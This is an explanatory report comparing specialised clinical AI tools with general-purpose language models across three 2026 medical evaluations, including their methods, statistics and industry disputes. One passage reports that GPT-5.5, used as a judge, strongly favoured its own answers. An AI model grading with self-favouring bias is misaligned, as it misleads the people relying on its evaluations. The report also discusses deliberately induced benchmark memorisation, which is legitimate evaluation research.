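$$\text{training: } P_\theta(a\mid q)\to P_{\theta'}(a\mid q)\qquad\quad \text{retrieval: } P_\theta(a\mid q)\to P_\theta(a\mid q,d)$$

θ′ stands for the parameters after training, and *d* for the documents that retrieval adds to the prompt. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested four clinical tools, all of which use retrieval.

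Retrieval is much faster to update than a model's training. On August 4, 2026, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature Medicine*, agreed to let doctors retrieve and cite its articles through OpenEvidence, starting the next day (*Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings*, 2026). Retrieved articles can also appear as citations for the doctor to check, whereas a model can't reliably trace a fact to the training document it came from. But retrieval helps only if the search finds the right passage and the model knows enough medicine to interpret it.

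In a press release about raising $250 million, OpenEvidence described its AI as trained only on medical literature instead of the entire internet. If that referred to pretraining, the product would be strong evidence for specialized data. But pretraining only on medical literature is hard to believe, because BioMedLM's PubMed text was only about a sixteenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used for a single model of modest size. The claim more likely describes the documents that the product searches, or extra training of an existing model.

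General-purpose models can use retrieval too. In the first two studies below, the researchers turned on web search for these models, so the studies compare retrieval from a curated medical library with retrieval from the open web.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) compared the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in three stages. Their study, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

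The first stage used 500 MedQA questions, and the second used 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. Three language models graded the HealthBench replies by majority vote, using criteria written by physicians. The third stage used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT during routine care. This stage also included the AI summary that appears above Google's search results, as an example of what any doctor gets from an ordinary search.

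Twelve American physicians rated the answers to these 100 questions without knowing which system had written them. Three of them, chosen at random, rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings. The exam and HealthBench figures below come from EMARKETER, which doesn't give exact MedQA scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (1–4) |
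|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.6–97.4% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6–97.4% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google's AI summary | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence missed 52 of the 500 questions and Gemini missed 13. OpenEvidence's result is surprisingly weak, given that the company had announced a perfect score on an official practice exam in 2025. On the clinicians' questions, the two paid clinical tools did about as well as Google's free summary, and all 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

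The individual ratings were noisy. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the disagreement among raters who scored the same answer and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement that would arise if the scores had landed on answers at random. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. Here it was between 0.10 and 0.20.

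Alpha was low partly because most answers were good. If nearly every score is a 3 or a 4, even random scores rarely differ by much, so *D<sub>e</sub>* is small and ordinary differences in taste push alpha toward zero. Raters' scores were within one point of each other 89–95% of the time. When the researchers sorted the scores into acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), a chance-adjusted measure of agreement was 0.55–0.83. That measure equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of cases in which two raters agree, so raters agreed on acceptability about 78–92% of the time. A single rating is therefore weak evidence, but each system's average comes from 300 sets of ratings.

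The lowest of OpenEvidence's four scores was 2.84, for clarity. If its overall 3.24 is a plain average of the four criteria, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is much closer to the general-purpose models. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

Raters' comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this conclusion. The researchers sorted 101 comments by type of error. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganized answers, but also 12 of the 33 about omitting safety-critical information, more than any other system. It received only 4 of the 20 complaints about factual errors, roughly the same as GPT-5.2 and Claude, with 3 each. These counts are suggestive at best because the comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterward.

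UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general-purpose models and OpenEvidence refused 1–3%. A refusal can be the right response from a tool that sticks to its own reference articles, but it probably cost UpToDate a lot. The researchers set refusals aside when they analyzed comments on low scores, which implies that refusals got low scores. If every refusal had scored 1, UpToDate's other answers would have averaged

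$$\frac{3.17-0.19\times 1}{0.81}\approx 3.7$$

which is higher than Gemini's average. If refusals scored 2, the figure is about 3.4. The ranking of UpToDate may therefore depend more on how often it answered than on how good its answers were.

The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. It covered 100 questions and found few such cases, so it could have detected only a large difference.

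### Objections from the reviewers and from OpenEvidence

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File*. The first draft had no physician ratings. It relied on MedQA and HealthBench, and a single OpenAI model did the grading.

One reviewer called the HealthBench comparison circular because OpenAI had written the benchmark, its GPT-4.1 graded the replies, and its GPT-5 was among the top systems. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a panel of models from three companies and added the 100 clinicians' questions with blinded ratings. The reviewer thought some circularity remained, because the three models on the panel were also the three under test, and asked that the physicians' ratings be the main evidence. The researchers agreed, and the published paper treats HealthBench as supplementary.

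The reviewers also raised the possibility of contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are both public. The clinicians' questions had never been on the web, and the same group of systems ranked highest on them, which is good evidence against that objection.

Unequal access was harder to fix. Vishwanath and colleagues queried the general-purpose models through programming interfaces, with settings they controlled, but typed their questions to the clinical tools into a web browser. Hidden instructions, length limits and formatting in the browser version could have affected the answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public programming interface. They declined a reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, arguing that doctors see the answers as the product formats them.

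The dates of access may also have favored the general-purpose models. During revision, the researchers replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models, which they queried in February 2026. For OpenEvidence they list both September 2025 and February 2026. If the exam and HealthBench results use the September answers, those two stages compare new general-purpose models with OpenEvidence as it was five months earlier. The researchers added the clinicians' questions during revision, so this problem shouldn't affect them.

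In response to the reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues also revised the paper's conclusions, removing a statement that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models may become increasingly artificial and limiting their claim to "particular tasks". They acknowledge that they can't say why the clinical tools did worse, because nobody outside the companies knows how the tools work.

OpenEvidence alleged a conflict of interest behind the study, and its senior author, Eric Oermann, has publicly responded. Spichak, who covered the dispute, describes the study as contested. Wu and colleagues cited it in July as a published article and noted no correction or retraction. The same New York group built Lang1, a specialized model, so a general bias against specialization seems unlikely. A conflict of interest would have little effect on the ratings, because the physicians didn't know which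 system they were rating. It could matter more for the choice of questions, which outsiders can't inspect.

Makers of both general models and clinical AI products dispute unfavorable tests. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recalls a *Nature Health* paper that led to headlines about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimating 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team objected that the researchers had prevented the model from asking follow-up questions, and that about 85% of the errors came from a single scenario.

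### OpenEvidence's users and their questions

A second June 2026 study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues), found the opposite. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on Real-POCQi, a new set of 620 questions drawn from those that American physicians had put to OpenEvidence in a single week of June. A language model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy.

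Physicians saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting, and said which was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty. In the main analysis they saw only the text of the answers, because citations might give away which system had written them. The researchers scored each system by its win difference, which for systems *A* and *B* is

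$$\Delta_{A,B}=P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)$$

where *P*(*A* ≻ *B*) is the share of comparisons in which physicians preferred *A*. Ties count for neither side. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, a difference of about 30 points. They called the other 40% a tie. The table averages each system's win difference over its three opponents.

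| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

These margins are large, but many of the preferences were mild. When the researchers counted only answers that a physician called "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6. Length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor results, since its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17 points when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

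OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the researchers has a position at the company, and the one who did the statistics fixed the analysis in advance and didn't know which system was which. The questions, answers and ratings are public, so other people can check them, unlike the 100 questions from NYU Langone.

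Still, only 149 of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the evaluation (1.2%), and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Both groups preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, account holders by 33.8 points and the others by 22.6. People who respond to such a survey may also differ from other doctors in ways that comparing these two groups wouldn't show. Agreement was also weak here. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and was only 0.09 on ease of checking.

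### Questions, judges and criteria

In each study, the type of system that did best was the type the questioners had chosen to use. Clinicians at NYU Langone had put their questions to a GPT model, and the physicians in the second study had put theirs to OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors use the two for different purposes. Many of the Real-POCQi questions ask for a fact that is in the literature, such as how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar in a patient with prediabetes, or what share of patients in a particular rectal cancer trial had a given stage of disease. A tool built to search medical articles should do well on these.

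The two studies' criteria also favored different strengths. Two of Feng and colleagues' five criteria covered sources and checking, and none covered clarity, on which OpenEvidence did worst in the other study. When a smaller group of physicians saw the citations as well as the text, OpenEvidence's lead on ease of checking rose from 26 points to 60. Vishwanath and colleagues didn't rate citations, an omission one of their reviewers had criticized.

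The two studies also judged answers differently. Specialists who compare two answers in their own field may notice small differences that a doctor from another field, rating one answer at a time, would miss and score the same. Feng and colleagues point out that the other study had far fewer judges, all at one institution, with no known matching of their specialties to the questions.

These differences don't fully account for the reversal, though. Feng and colleagues also ran their comparison on 187 HealthBench questions, which are unrelated to OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by a smaller margin of 14 points. Vishwanath and colleagues also used HealthBench, and there OpenEvidence trailed every general-purpose model by at least 14 points. The two studies drew different samples, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The questions probably matter,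 but something about the grading or the answers themselves must differ too.

Automated grading may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had a weak negative correlation with the physicians'. This casts doubt on GPT-5.2's HealthBench result in the other study, where GPT-5.2 was one of the three graders, although a fixed list of criteria leaves less room for favoritism. In Feng and colleagues' study, the model judges still generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, so physicians' familiarity with the product can't be the only reason it won.

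The two studies disagree less about accuracy than their titles suggest. On doctors' real questions, Vishwanath and colleagues found OpenEvidence's accuracy comparable to that of the general-purpose models, and Feng and colleagues found it better.

### NOHARM and potentially harmful advice

NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues first described in 2025 and revised in July 2026, evaluates a system's advice by what would happen to the patient if someone simply followed it. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians altered the details so that nobody could recognize the patients, and specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

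For each case, eight general-purpose models proposed both good and bad actions. Physicians merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 options, and three specialists or other physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A good reply should include any action rated 7 or higher, and leaving one out is an error of omission. Actions rated 3 or lower are harmful, and recommending one is an error of commission. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm, but the error counts as severe only if all three raters gave that score.

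The main score combines precision and recall, weighted by severity. If *A* is the set of actions that a reply should include, then recall is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}w_i c_i}{\sum_{i\in A}w_i}$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the reply covers action *i*, ½ if it covers it partly and 0 if it omits it. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1, 8 or 24 for actions whose omission risks mild, moderate or severe harm. Suppose a case has one action of each of the two heavier kinds and four mild ones, for a total weight of 36. A reply that omits all four mild actions has a recall of 32/36, or 89%. A reply that omits only the severe one has 12/36, or 33%.

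Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools. A language model graded each reply by matching it to the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, but the grading was strict and often counted advice as missing when a reply only implied it.

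The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error and scored higher overall than the best model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best open model. Bias in the benchmark is unlikely to explain these results, since general-purpose models proposed the actions and did the grading, which should have favored other general-purpose models.

Instructions explain some of the clinical tools' lead. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the prompt interfered with the tools' existing instructions on writing medical advice. The tools stayed ahead even with the prompt, so instructions don't explain the whole lead. The researchers also improved the general-purpose models' replies, without using medical data, by having a strong model from another company review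 them.

Wu and colleagues also included Google's MedGemma models, which are a more direct test of biomedical training data because they have extra medical training but don't search for documents. They report an advantage for the retrieval tools but none for MedGemma. When they fine-tuned a small version of MedGemma on the 330 tasks they had made public, it did almost perfectly on those tasks but not on the private ones. They were deliberately trying to make the model memorize the tasks, so the result doesn't show that careful fine-tuning would fail, but it does show how easily a model can do well on a medical test without learning the medicine it covers.

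In *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Mullie (2026), Doximity's head of medical AI, claimed first place for Doximity. Two weeks later, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claimed first place for AMBOSS on the same results. Wu and colleagues reported no significant difference in rates of severe error among the four clinical tools, which came from Doximity, AMBOSS, OpenEvidence and Glass Health.

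That isn't surprising, because 1,100 tasks built from 100 cases contain much less information than 1,100 separate cases would. Results for variants of the same case were correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. With *n* tasks in groups of *m* and a correlation of ρ within each group, the equivalent number of independent tasks is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With *m* = 11, that comes to between about 116 and 183.

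OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Fortune (2026) that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests, and that NOHARM had not been peer reviewed. Wu and colleagues report that one company asked for a repeat because it was updating its system at the time, but this was in a side test run by hand, and they show both results. To keep the companies from storing the cases, they asked for access that retained no data. They also found no system that did much better on the public cases than on the private ones, which would have been a sign of memorization. The Real-POCQi study, which favors OpenEvidence, has not been peer reviewed either.

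The side test bears on the *Nature Medicine* result. Where Wu and colleagues had both kinds of access to a product, its answers scored lower when people typed in the questions by hand than when a program sent them. The two sets of tests took place up to two months apart, so updates could explain some of the difference. The three studies compare as follows:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
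|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence's users | Consultations with Stanford specialists |
| Judges | 12 physicians | 149 physicians | A language model, using physicians' ratings of each action |
| Access to the clinical products | Web browser | Programming interface | Programming interface |
| Date of access | By February 2026 | June 2026 | May–June 2026 |
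| Better systems | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

The clinical products did worse than the general models in the *Nature Medicine* study, which used the browser versions, and better in the two studies that used programming interfaces a few months later. Three studies are too few to establish why, and the products may have improved over the spring. But differences in access and timing could explain as much of the reversal as differences in the questions and judges. Doctors mostly use the browser versions, so if access is the cause, the *Nature Medicine* result may be closer to what they get.

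### The trial with 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial to see whether AI helps doctors with the same cases. They recruited 101 practicing generalists, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two using ordinary reference sources with no AI, two using GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two using any resource they liked. The order varied by physician, and the researchers scored the plans the same way as the models' replies.

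Physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4 or a free choice of resources than with ordinary sources alone. The benefit came from a general-purpose model that the researchers had not trained further on medical data. The benefit was modest, partly because some physicians hardly used the AI. Those who did use it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and still scored lower than the leading models did on their own.

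The reason is in the chat records, where GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If physicians had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. Bean and colleagues found a similar loss among members of the public. Training the models on more biomedical data would do little to fix the problem in either group.

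OpenEvidence (2026) publicized a different finding, that physicians who could use any tool chose OpenEvidence more often than ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other outside chatbots combined. That is evidence of popularity, not quality. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans, and they caution that physicians could use several tools on the same case.

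### Darwin

OpenEvidence has made the clearest recent claim that a specialized system beats the best general-purpose ones. Besides the perfect MedQA score, the company reported that Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*). The company says these scores beat those of the next-best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7.

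MedXpertQA covers 17 specialties and is meant to test expert reasoning more than recall, according to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*. Even the best models score well below 100% on it, so a lead on MedXpertQA is more informative than a lead on MedQA. For comparison, Gemma 4 31B scored 58.6% in NAVER's tests. The HealthBench score is harder to interpret because it depends on whether the graders correct for answer length, as with KMed.

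TechTarget reports that OpenEvidence ran the NOHARM evaluation of Darwin itself. About 70% of NOHARM's cases are private, and the rest had been public since June. Unless Wu's group ran the private cases for OpenEvidence, Darwin's score comes from the public cases alone, so it can't be compared with a score on the private cases to check for memorization.

In its launch materials, as TechTarget describes them, OpenEvidence says it built Darwin for the hardest clinical cases and for research, but not what data it used to train the model. Only partner institutions and researchers have access to it. The company has said more about the three models it released for ordinary use at the same time, which differ mainly in how long they search. Osler answers in under five seconds, Sackett searches in more rounds and takes about 30 seconds, and Snow spends about five minutes on a full report. Outsiders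 can't tell how much of Darwin's lead comes from medical training, from searching or from the model that OpenEvidence started with.

OpenEvidence cautions against reading too much into the scores because all four tests measure a model working without a doctor. It says clinical tools should ultimately be judged by whether their answers help physicians make better decisions, the standard set by Feng and colleagues in a study that OpenEvidence helped to run.
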